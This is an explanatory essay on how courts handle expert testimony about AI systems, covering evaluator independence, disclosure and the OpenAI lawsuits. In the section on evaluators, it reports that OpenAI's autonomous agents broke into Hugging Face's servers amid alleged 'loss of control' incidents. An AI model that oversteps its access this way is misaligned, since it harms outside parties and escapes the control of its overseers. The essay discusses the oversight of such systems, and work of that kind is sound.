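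The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered the amendment in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Peter Engilis had sprayed Roundup for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, used a standard method called differential etiology, in which a doctor lists every plausible cause of an illness and eliminates them one at a time. Schneider eliminated obesity because a "fact sheet" of uncertain authorship said Engilis was not obese.

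Monsanto's lawyer showed Schneider medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014. Anything over 30 counts as obese. Schneider replied that body mass index was a crude measure, but conceded that he had never met Engilis and could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity did not cause this cancer, citing his 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before. Neither argument was in his written report.

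The trial judge excluded Engilis's expert. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his cancer, so Monsanto won without a trial. Christen (2025), in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, upheld the ruling for a unanimous panel. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had said that judges should apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission. Christen explained that the rule admits more than the old general acceptance test did, but with "no presumption in favor of admission". Even shaky testimony has to satisfy the rule before the jury can hear it.

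Christen treated the amendment as a clarification and said the result would have been the same under the old text. The amendment may still change what trial judges do. The judge who excluded Schneider had once said that the Ninth Circuit was "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits", according to Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*. Engilis now binds the federal judge in San Francisco who is hearing the Soelberg estate's case against OpenAI, but it does not guarantee strict screening. In the Musk case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited Engilis in the same order that admitted Wazzan's debatable estimate of Musk's share of OpenAI's value.

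Christen's comments on experience may be more useful to AI experts than her comments on the amendment. She said that a doctor's clinical experience might be enough for a rare, little-studied disease, but not for a common one with a large literature. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could rely heavily on experience when testifying about a new kind of failure, but one who ignored published work on a well-known failure would be in Schneider's position.

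### The factors applied to DNA software

United States v. Gissantaner illustrates how judges apply the factors to complicated software. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to the roommate of Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon who could not legally possess a gun. An analyst concluded that the DNA on the pistol came from three people, which is too many to separate reliably by eye, so the state police laboratory used a program called STRmix. It attributed 68 per cent of the DNA to one person, 25 per cent to another and 7 per cent to a third. Gissantaner matched the third. The program calculated that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to the mixture than if he had not.

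That number is not the probability that he held the gun. His share of the DNA was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells, and he could have passed those cells to his roommate in a handshake.

The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general but disagreed about whether it was reliable for this sample. She excluded the evidence, partly because she doubted that people independent of the developers had tested the program enough, and partly because it was still controversial among computer scientists. But her main concern was the state laboratory. Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020) summarised her ruling as a criticism of the laboratory for not properly validating the software on samples this complex.

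The Sixth Circuit reversed her in March 2021. Sutton (2021) held in *United States v. Gissantaner* that she had misunderstood three of the factors. A method is testable if someone can check it, and researchers can check STRmix by mixing DNA from known people and seeing whom the program identifies. Peer review requires other scientists to examine a study, but outsiders don't have to write it. General acceptance does not require unanimity.

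Sutton also thought the validation data resolved her doubts. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix. In one study, researchers compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them, and the program excluded 99.1 per cent. That leaves roughly 2,700 wrong inclusions, but most had likelihood ratios far below 49 million. The state laboratory had tested a mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 3.2 per cent of the DNA, or 32 picograms, both less than Gissantaner's share, and a sample from an old case at 4 per cent and 10 picograms. The FBI had validated the program at similarly low levels, and an article pooling results from 31 laboratories supported its use with small contributors.

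However, the state laboratory had shown only that it tested the program on such small samples, and had not supplied the error rates. Sutton faulted Neff for declining the government's offer of more data. If the error rates did not exist, he wrote, the defence could raise that on cross-examination. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because Neff was asking whether the method worked for the kind of sample in front of her. The FBI's results and the 31-laboratory article probably justify the outcome anyway. An AI developer with a single in-house test would have no comparable evidence.

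The Third Circuit followed Gissantaner in 2026 in a case about TrueAllele, a competing program. In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) relied on a study that found a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent. The government's expert put the rate for human analysts at 2 to 6 per cent. Five unrelated programs had also produced similar results from the same DNA.

### The same questions for AI

There is no equivalent ruling on a large language model. The nearest thing to guidance is Baker and Hobart's (2025) chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, which is new in the fourth edition of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, a handbook that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to federal judges. When they wrote the chapter, Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI. They doubt that a leading case will ever settle the admissibility of AI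 evidence, as one did for DNA, because each AI application has its own purpose, data and design.

When a party wants the court to believe an AI system's output, the system is the method, so the judge asks how often it is wrong. When an evaluator testifies about a model, the evaluation is the method and the model is what it measures. The evaluation can be reliable even if the model is a chatbot that often gives dangerous advice, just as a thermometer can be accurate when the patient has a fever.

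**Testing.** Baker and Hobart would have the judge first determine what the expert tested, which could be the algorithm, the training data, the training method or the whole system. A ChatGPT user talks to a model that operates under the company's instructions and behind its safety filters, so a test of the model alone could make the product look more or less dangerous than it is. Developers also update and retire models, so an evaluator may only be able to test a later version than the one the plaintiff used. The expert would then need evidence that the two versions behave alike. Otherwise there would be the kind of gap between data and conclusion that led to the exclusion of Joiner's experts.

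The judge also needs to know what counts as a right answer. Baker and Hobart contrast medical AI, which researchers can check against whether a tumour was there, with programs that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Safety evaluations are somewhere in between. It's fairly easy to agree on whether a reply contains instructions for self-harm, but much harder to say whether the reply would have led someone to act on them. Evaluators can borrow an idea from the DNA laboratories by training a model to have a known dangerous behaviour, then checking whether their evaluation detects it.

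A system may do well on one population and badly on another. The FBI's face-recognition program has an 86 per cent match rate when it returns at least fifty candidates from state driving-licence photographs, and Baker and Hobart warn that this rate would not hold for the population of another country. For a chatbot, the relevant population includes conversations as well as people. If adult researchers wrote all the test prompts in careful English, a judge should ask whether the results hold for distressed teenagers who write in slang.

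**Error rate.** A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt, so one correct reply does not show that the next will be correct. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tries the prompt once will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time. With ten tries the chance of missing it is about 82 per cent, and with a hundred about 13 per cent. The 2 per cent is the model's failure rate. The chances of missing the problem are the evaluation's error rates, which are the ones that matter under Daubert. An expert who gives the jury only the model's failure rate has not told them how likely the test was to miss a problem.

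The kind of error that matters depends on what the expert wants to prove. In the DNA cases, the courts focused on false positives because a false match could help convict an innocent person. If OpenAI's expert testifies that a model passed a test, the judge should care most about how often dangerous models pass it. If the families' expert testifies that the model failed, the judge should care about how often acceptable models fail it.

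**Peer review.** Baker and Hobart describe a Stanford program that diagnosed lung disease from chest X-rays. Outside reviewers found that it relied partly on whether the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine credible peer review of an AI system without access to its algorithm, weights (the numbers it learned in training) and data. This is much stricter than Sutton's standard, under which publication in a peer-reviewed journal is usually enough. Sutton's standard is more realistic for evaluations, since a reviewer can judge a test's design without the model's weights. But Baker and Hobart are right about claims that depend on how a model works internally.

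**Standards.** DNA laboratories follow validation guidelines that an FBI-sponsored group published in 2015. Baker and Hobart say any operating standards for AI are voluntary, and suggest judges ask instead whether operators keep checking a system against known results. An evaluator can partly make up for the lack of standards by writing down the test procedure and the pass mark before seeing any results.

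**General acceptance.** Specialists can accept a field without accepting a particular product. Baker and Hobart point out that many people accept the idea of driverless cars but do not think any particular model is ready for the road. Acceptance also depends on who counts as a specialist. In Anderson, the defence argued that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept TrueAllele, and Bove answered that the relevant community was forensic DNA specialists. A party relying on a chatbot evaluation might similarly argue that only other evaluators count. That would be a mistake if the test is meant to measure psychological harm, because psychologists are better placed to judge whether it does.

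### Do judges let in too much, or keep out too much?

The committee's complaint that judges admit weak methods and leave the rest to the jury is partly right. Sutton and Bove both left remaining doubts to cross-examination, but only after finding the software reliable, which is the order the rule requires. Their reading of testability is more worrying. Bove held that this factor favoured the government because it was feasible to test TrueAllele. Anyone with access to an AI model can test it somehow, so on this reading the factor would exclude almost nothing. Judges would do better to give most weight to the results of tests already run. Those results were strong for TrueAllele but may be thin for a recently devised AI evaluation.

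It is hard to tell whether the amendment has helped. DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* reported that eighteen months later, lawyers and judges still disagreed about whether it had changed anything.

Plaintiffs' lawyers make a strong argument that strict screening favours whoever holds the data. Element (b) requires experts to have sufficient facts, and in a case about an AI model the developer has most of them. Nick Dellefave, a litigator who wrote about the Reference Manual chapter for defence lawyers, expects the decisive disputes to be over access to algorithms and training data. The problem arises even with well-tested programs. For example, TrueAllele's developer had co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies of it that the government presented.

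The burden of proof makes this worse because it falls on the families. The company can still win by attacking their case if a judge excludes its expert for lack of data, but the families lose if the judge excludes their only expert on causation, as happened to Engilis.

Schneider could have met Engilis, who was his own client, weighed him and read his medical records. The plaintiffs lost under strict screening because their expert had not done work he could have done. It would be unfair to treat an AI evaluator the same way if the developer had withheld the model version or chat logs the evaluator needed. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of companies that plead trade secrets, because judges can seal records or limit who sees them. They think a judge should exclude AI output if the party offering it won't disclose material information about it even on those terms. That rule doesn't help a family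 whose own expert needs the developer's data. In that case, the judge has to decide what the developer must hand over before ruling on whether the expert had enough information.

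## Independence: when an expert's ties to a developer matter

Besides controlling the data, a developer employs most of the people who know its models well and decides which outsiders may study a model before release. Someone who knows enough to give a useful opinion about an AI system may therefore depend on one side of the case for a salary or for access to the model.

An expert is independent if they have no stake in the result and nobody with a stake can put pressure on them. An OpenAI engineer who holds shares in the company is not independent, however honest she is. Impartiality is about how an expert treats the evidence. The same engineer would be acting impartially if she told the jury about the three tests a model failed as well as the nine it passed. Bias is a leaning towards one answer, and people often don't notice their own. An evaluator who has warned about chatbots for years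 may have no money at stake and try hard to be fair, but still read an ambiguous reply as a dangerous one.

A payslip from the developer shows that an evaluator lacks independence, and missing test results suggest a lack of impartiality. Bias is harder to prove, but a court could ask the evaluator to score the same transcripts again without knowing which company's model wrote them.

### English, Canadian and American answers

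The best-known statement of an expert's duties in English law comes from a case about the *Ikarian Reefer*, a Panamanian ship that ran aground and caught fire. The insurers alleged arson, and Mr Justice Cresswell had serious difficulties with how some of the experts understood their role, according to HKA's *The servant of two masters*. He listed experts' duties in his judgment of February 1993. Expert evidence must be the expert's own work, whatever the pressures of the lawsuit, and an expert must never act as an advocate. According to the summary in *Simon Morrow on the case for neutral court-appointed experts*, experts must also consider facts that count against their opinion and admit when a question falls outside their field. The Court of Appeal later disagreed with Cresswell about the fire and found for the insurers, but it approved his list.

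A review of English civil justice complained that experts favoured whoever hired them and that an "expert industry" had grown up, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Expert Evidence*. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, under which an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client, followed a few years later. The Ministry of Justice now requires experts to summarise the range of opinion on a disputed point and give reasons for their own. If others in the field wanted a month of testing, an evaluator who told an English court that a week was enough would have to disclose that.

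A tie to one side does not automatically disqualify an expert in an English court. In the Factortame litigation in 2002, the Court of Appeal said that an expert should ideally have no interest in the result, but that a judge may still admit evidence from one who does.

Canada's Supreme Court made an expert's fairness a condition of admissibility in *White Burgess v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). A company's shareholders hired a new accounting firm, Grant Thornton, which found errors in the previous auditors' work. They sued those auditors and chose Susan MacMillan, a partner at Grant Thornton, as their expert, according to York University's *Revisiting Expert Evidence* (2015). The auditors objected that she could hardly be neutral about her own firm's findings. The first judge excluded her whole statement, but the appeal court restored it, and the Supreme Court agreed that she could testify.

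Under this decision, a judge must exclude an expert who is unable or unwilling to be fair. Hicks Morley's *SCC Clarifies Test for Qualifying as an Expert Witness* (2015) quotes the Court's "acid test", which is whether the opinion would stay the same if the other side had hired the expert. If the expert only appears to lack independence, that affects how much weight the opinion gets. Gowling WLG, a law firm, calls the threshold for admission "not onerous". An expert's sworn promise to be fair normally meets it, unless the opponent shows a realistic reason for doubt. The Court thought that an ordinary job with one of the parties would seldom be enough to exclude an expert, but that a direct financial interest in the result was more worrying. A Canadian judge might therefore admit an OpenAI engineer on a fixed salary and hesitate over one whose shares would lose much of their value if the company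 lost.

American judges would usually let an expert with ties to a developer testify. Rule 702 does not mention independence, so the opponent normally exposes the ties on cross-examination and the jury decides how much they matter. In Musk's case, jurors could weigh Stuart Russell's hourly fee, but it did not affect whether they could hear him.

Ties can still affect admissibility indirectly. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges asked whether the experts' opinions came from research they were already doing or were formed in order to testify. The rules committee later included this question in its notes. The question is of limited use for AI developers' tests, which can be independent of litigation but still subject to commercial pressure. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before anyone sued over it, but the company had a launch date to meet.

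The American approach works best when jurors can see which side a tie could bias an expert toward. They know why a paid witness might help the client, but they are less likely to guess that an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to do next year's research.

### Why judges seldom appoint their own experts

Rule 706 lets federal judges avoid partisan experts. A judge may appoint any expert who agrees to serve, whether the parties or the judge chose that expert. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and either side may take the expert's deposition, call the expert to testify and cross-examine the expert. In most civil cases the parties share the cost as the judge directs. The parties may still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the neutral expert.

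Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five of the judges they surveyed had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so only once. Many judges thought the parties should present their own cases. Others realised too late that they needed help, or could not find a suitable neutral person or a fair way to pay one. There is also a risk that jurors will simply defer to an expert the judge chose.

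A neutral expert doesn't always settle the matter either. The two that Judge Neff appointed in the Gissantaner case disagreed with each other.

Neutral experts are probably even harder to find for AI. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer, depend on one for access, or have publicly criticised one. Even if the judge in a ChatGPT case found a willing professor with none of these ties, the judge would still have to order OpenAI to let the professor study the model.

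### The Horizon prosecutions

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a court relies on an engineer whose employer built the system in dispute. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and had prosecuted more than 700 people by 2015.

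Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon since the 1990s, gave evidence that the system was reliable. In October 2010 he testified at the trial of Seema Misra, who had run a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Prosecutors accused her of stealing about £74,000. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

On 29 September, less than two weeks before the trial, Jenkins had written an internal note about a fault that affected about 60 branches. It could make a branch's books appear to balance while the Post Office's central records still showed a discrepancy. Nobody gave the note to Misra's lawyers. The jury did hear about an earlier fault at a branch in Falkirk. The new fault arose in a later version of Horizon than the one Misra used, so it would not have explained her losses. But the note would have helped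 her lawyers argue that Horizon could produce false figures without the subpostmaster knowing. They needed such evidence because English courts presumed that computers worked properly.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, compared Jenkins's witness statements with an independent review that described two Horizon faults. Jenkins had told the reviewers about both faults but had not mentioned them in his statements for the courts. Clarke advised that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert and that his credibility was "fatally undermined". The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but people it had already convicted did not learn of the advice until 2020.

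In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in May 2024.

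Jenkins gave evidence to the public inquiry for four days in June 2024 and said that he had not understood an expert's duties. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained the "fiction" that the system's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

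Cresswell had listed the duties of experts 17 years before Misra's trial, and the criminal courts imposed similar ones. These duties did not protect her, because they depended on Jenkins knowing about them and on the prosecution checking that he had complied. His job at Fujitsu could have affected his evidence without leading him to lie, if he was used to treating faults as things his colleagues found and fixed rather than as reasons to doubt a prosecution.

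The same could easily happen with an AI developer. An engineer who testifies that a model passed its safety tests may know of a dozen unusual failures that the team considered solved. Jurors should hear about those failures, and the other side should be able to challenge the engineer's opinion that they do not matter.

### Who pays evaluators, and who lets them in

Courts may soon need to apply these ideas to third-party evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In the best-known incident, in July, a group of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission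 and would be obvious witnesses.

Also in November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company or study its internal systems. The published terms show many ways a developer can influence an evaluator it doesn't employ.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit is taking no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. This removes an obvious reason to question Transluce's independence, but Transluce also hopes to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, which needs OpenAI's agreement. A cross-examiner could fairly ask whether Transluce would risk that opportunity by publishing a harsh report.

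A developer that pays for evaluations may also shop around. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that commissions five evaluators, whose mistakes are unrelated, has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. If it publishes only that report, the public sees a clean result from an evaluator who may have been honest. To prevent this, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry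 body, would help to set up. This would weaken the link between an evaluator and any one developer, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff who come in. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and it chooses which employees they can speak to. If other employees approach them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,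 and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had reduced the scope of the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer in talks that were still under way, and that the evaluators already had the company's largest training run of its kind, with transcripts and monitoring systems. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so an outsider can't tell who is right. The dispute suggests that Apollo is willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it still needs, and a Canadian judge would want to know that about its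 experts.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a court, these limits on publication are the most serious restriction because they can hide the basis of an expert's opinion. If an expert testified that the evaluations missed deception but couldn't show the examples, jurors would have no way to check the claim against them.

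Transluce's summary of its terms doesn't cover who may end the pilot early. Disputes go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and the board's safety committee, so no outsider decides them. OpenAI also controls the building and the computers, so it could make the work impossible without formally ending it. An evaluator would be a stronger witness if its contract let it finish and publish after a disagreement.

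Evaluators' own standards mostly address these problems through disclosure. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Disclosure helps a court because an opponent can question a witness about a documented limitation, but it doesn't make the evaluator independent.

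Some of the people who wrote the standards also have a stake in them. Brundage's co-authors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, who could expect more work if auditing became normal. Some critics have a stake too. Mother Jones attacked the November agreements in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), where it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. These ties are reasons to check the arguments, but they do not refute them.

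The four evaluators are not equally independent. ITPro reported that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. This makes Goodfire's position closer to a consultant's, even though it will also publish findings. A judge should look at the terms of each engagement and give little weight to the label "independent assessor".

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators inside a company rely on its employees to tell them where to look. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke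 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in an open letter. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question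 the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle this. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence leaves other employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers asked it to set out clear rules. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

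The November agreements let Apollo discuss confidential matters only with approved employees and require someone to keep a record of formal conversations. A record would protect an employee against a false accusation of leaking, but it could also let the company see who had pointed the evaluators to a problem. An employee who remembered October might therefore say nothing, and the evaluator might then testify honestly that nobody had raised concerns.

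If Korbak testified against OpenAI, the company could no longer threaten his job, so he would be more independent of it than he was in September. Its lawyers would say he was biased because he resented being fired. They might be right, but he could still give reliable fact testimony about what METR asked for and what OpenAI provided. Jurors would have more reason for caution if he gave an opinion on whether the company took safety seriously.

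### Are the best-informed experts ever independent?

The strongest objection to strict rules on independence is that the people who best know a frontier model (one of the most advanced) nearly always have ties to its developer. Outsiders can't learn as much by testing the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

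In the METR and Redwood investigation, researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The researchers were clearly not speaking for OpenAI, but someone who had worked for a year on the agents under investigation would have understood the records much better.

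A rule that excluded everyone with ties would therefore be a mistake. It would leave jurors with witnesses whose main qualification was that they had never worked at a developer. Like strict screening in general, it would also hurt plaintiffs most. The Canadian threshold is about right. Judges should exclude the few witnesses who cannot or will not be fair and let the jury weigh the ties of the others.

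But insiders' greater knowledge is not a reason to trust them more. Jenkins probably knew Horizon as well as anyone, which made his omissions harder for a jury to notice. His evidence would have done far less damage if Misra's lawyers had seen his note and Fujitsu's other records of faults.

Courts could use an insider's knowledge without relying on the insider's judgment. An engineer from the developer would testify about how the team built and tested the model, and would have to disclose every known fault that bore on the dispute. An outside expert with access to the same records would then give an opinion on what the tests supported. The engineer would still make judgments in deciding what counts as a fault, but a written definition, such as any reply that a tester marked as harmful, would remove some of that discretion.

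Some former employees can offer both knowledge and independence. But a former employee may still hold shares in the company, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly when developers release new models every few months.

A judge could look at an evaluator's past work. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in revealed how large the break-in was, even though OpenAI had given the investigators access and could refuse it next time. Published findings that damage a company the evaluator depends on are better evidence of fairness than a sworn promise. A new evaluator will not have that record, so the judge would have to rely more on the terms of its contract.

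## Cross-examination and disclosure: what the other side must be able to check

A judge who lets an evaluator with ties to a developer testify relies on the opposing lawyer to bring out those ties in cross-examination, the questioning of a witness called by the other side. An opinion has cross-examination robustness if it still looks sound after the lawyer has questioned the expert and checked the data and method.

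Cross-examiners test the basis of an opinion by asking what the expert read, measured or left out. Monsanto's lawyer, for example, showed Andrew Schneider medical records that contradicted his assumption about Peter Engilis's weight. Cross-examiners test the method by asking how often it is wrong. They also look for inconsistencies between the testimony and the expert's articles, earlier testimony and deposition, and they ask who pays the expert and who could damage the expert's career.

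Lawyers need time to prepare cross-examination questions. Suppose families sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and their evaluator tells the jury that 120 of her 2,000 test conversations produced dangerous replies. If OpenAI's lawyer first hears this at trial, he cannot find out by the next morning whether she ran another 8,000 conversations and left them out.

### What an expert must disclose before trial

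In federal civil cases, Rule 26(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an expert whom a party hires for the case to write and sign a report. It must contain:

- all the opinions the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for them;
- the facts or data the expert considered;
- any exhibits the expert will use to support the opinions;
- the expert's qualifications, including publications from the past ten years;
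- the cases in which the expert testified as an expert in the past four years;
- the expert's pay for the work.

Unless the judge sets another date, the other side must receive the expert's report at least 90 days before trial, and can then depose the expert. A party that fails to disclose something normally cannot use it at trial, unless the failure was harmless or had a good reason.

"Considered" covers more than the data that supports the opinion. An evaluator who read a developer's list of known failures and decided that it did not matter would still have to disclose it. But the rule protects draft reports and most of an expert's correspondence with the lawyers, so an opponent may never see an early draft that called the results inconclusive. English courts require somewhat more disclosure, because an expert's report must state the substance of the expert's instructions.

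Employees usually disclose much less. An OpenAI engineer who does not regularly testify for the company would not have to write a full report; the company's lawyers would only have to identify the subject of the engineer's expert testimony and summarise its facts and opinions. The witness who knows the model best may therefore put less in writing than the other experts, and the families would have to get the rest through depositions and requests for documents.

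### Why a report cannot replace a witness

A party might prefer to avoid disclosure and cross-examination by giving the jury a report that somebody else wrote. OpenAI tried something similar in Musk's case. It wanted the jury to know that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had looked into its conversion to a for-profit public benefit corporation and had not objected.

In a March 2026 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let OpenAI's witnesses say they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not what the attorneys general had decided. She excluded two press releases as hearsay, along with California's agreement with the company and Delaware's letter of non-objection. Neither office was sending a witness, so she thought the jury would hear a one-sided account of the negotiations "without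 the ability to cross-examine".

She also restricted evidence about the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which the company relied. She was less concerned about hearsay than about OpenAI benefiting from the firm's reputation. The jury would have needed a "mini-trial" to judge how much the investigation was worth. The same problem would arise if a developer told jurors that an independent evaluator had cleared its model.

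The judge excluded deposition testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal, because no witness at trial had written it. But she allowed testimony about an Economist article on AI regulation by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, because they could answer questions about it.

### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives criminal defendants the right to question the prosecution's witnesses. Prosecutors may not use an absent witness's "testimonial" statements unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. Justice Kagan explained at the start of her opinion in *Smith v. Arizona*, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *State of Arizona v. Smith*, that the ban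 covers laboratory results.

Prosecutors had often avoided the ban by calling a different analyst to give an opinion based on the absent analyst's work. Courts disagreed about whether this was allowed, according to UNC School of Government's *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (2024). In Smith's case, an analyst named Rast had tested suspected drugs but did not testify. The prosecution called another analyst, Longoni, who relied on Rast's notes and report. Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS announces Confrontation Clause prohibits expert witness testifying about non testifying experts* reported that the Arizona appeals court accepted this because the jury was supposed to treat Rast's records only as the basis for Longoni's opinion.

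On 21 June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. If an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements, and they support the expert's opinion only if they are true, the jury is being asked to accept them as true, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona*. This is plainly right, because if Rast had mixed up the samples, Longoni's opinion would have been wrong, and he could not have told the jury whether that had happened.

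In Smith, the Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) pointed out. Lower courts have since split on whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report without telling the jury what was in it. Furman reported that most courts read Smith as forbidding this too. The rules committee considered changing Rule 703, which lets experts rely on some hearsay, but put the idea aside because the Supreme Court will probably settle the question.

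The majority's reading is better, because an expert who keeps quiet about the source gives the defence even less to question. Its drawback is that laboratories must sometimes repeat a test after an analyst leaves, and repeating an AI evaluation may be impossible if the developer has retired the model.

### What happens to a published AI audit

Suppose prosecutors charge an executive with lying to a regulator about a model's safety, and their best evidence is an outside audit. If they commissioned the audit for the case, it is almost certainly testimonial, and the people who did the work would have to testify. An audit that evaluators published a year earlier for general readers probably isn't testimonial, but the hearsay rule could still keep it out.

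An audit with a dozen authors has no obvious witness. A co-author who only read out a colleague's scores would be in Longoni's position. The best witness would be someone who helped design the tests and studied the raw transcripts, which record the model's behaviour rather than an absent colleague's view of it.

The Confrontation Clause does not apply to civil cases such as the ChatGPT litigation, but hearsay is still a problem. The families could not simply hand the jury an evaluator's published report to prove that a model was dangerous. They would have several other options:

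- Their own expert could draw on the report if Rule 703 allowed it, but could not simply pass on its results, just as Russell could not pass on other people's estimates of extinction risk.
- They could use the report to show that OpenAI received a warning by a certain date, because that does not depend on whether the warning was correct.
- If a government body wrote the report after an investigation that the law authorised, an exception for public records might let it in.

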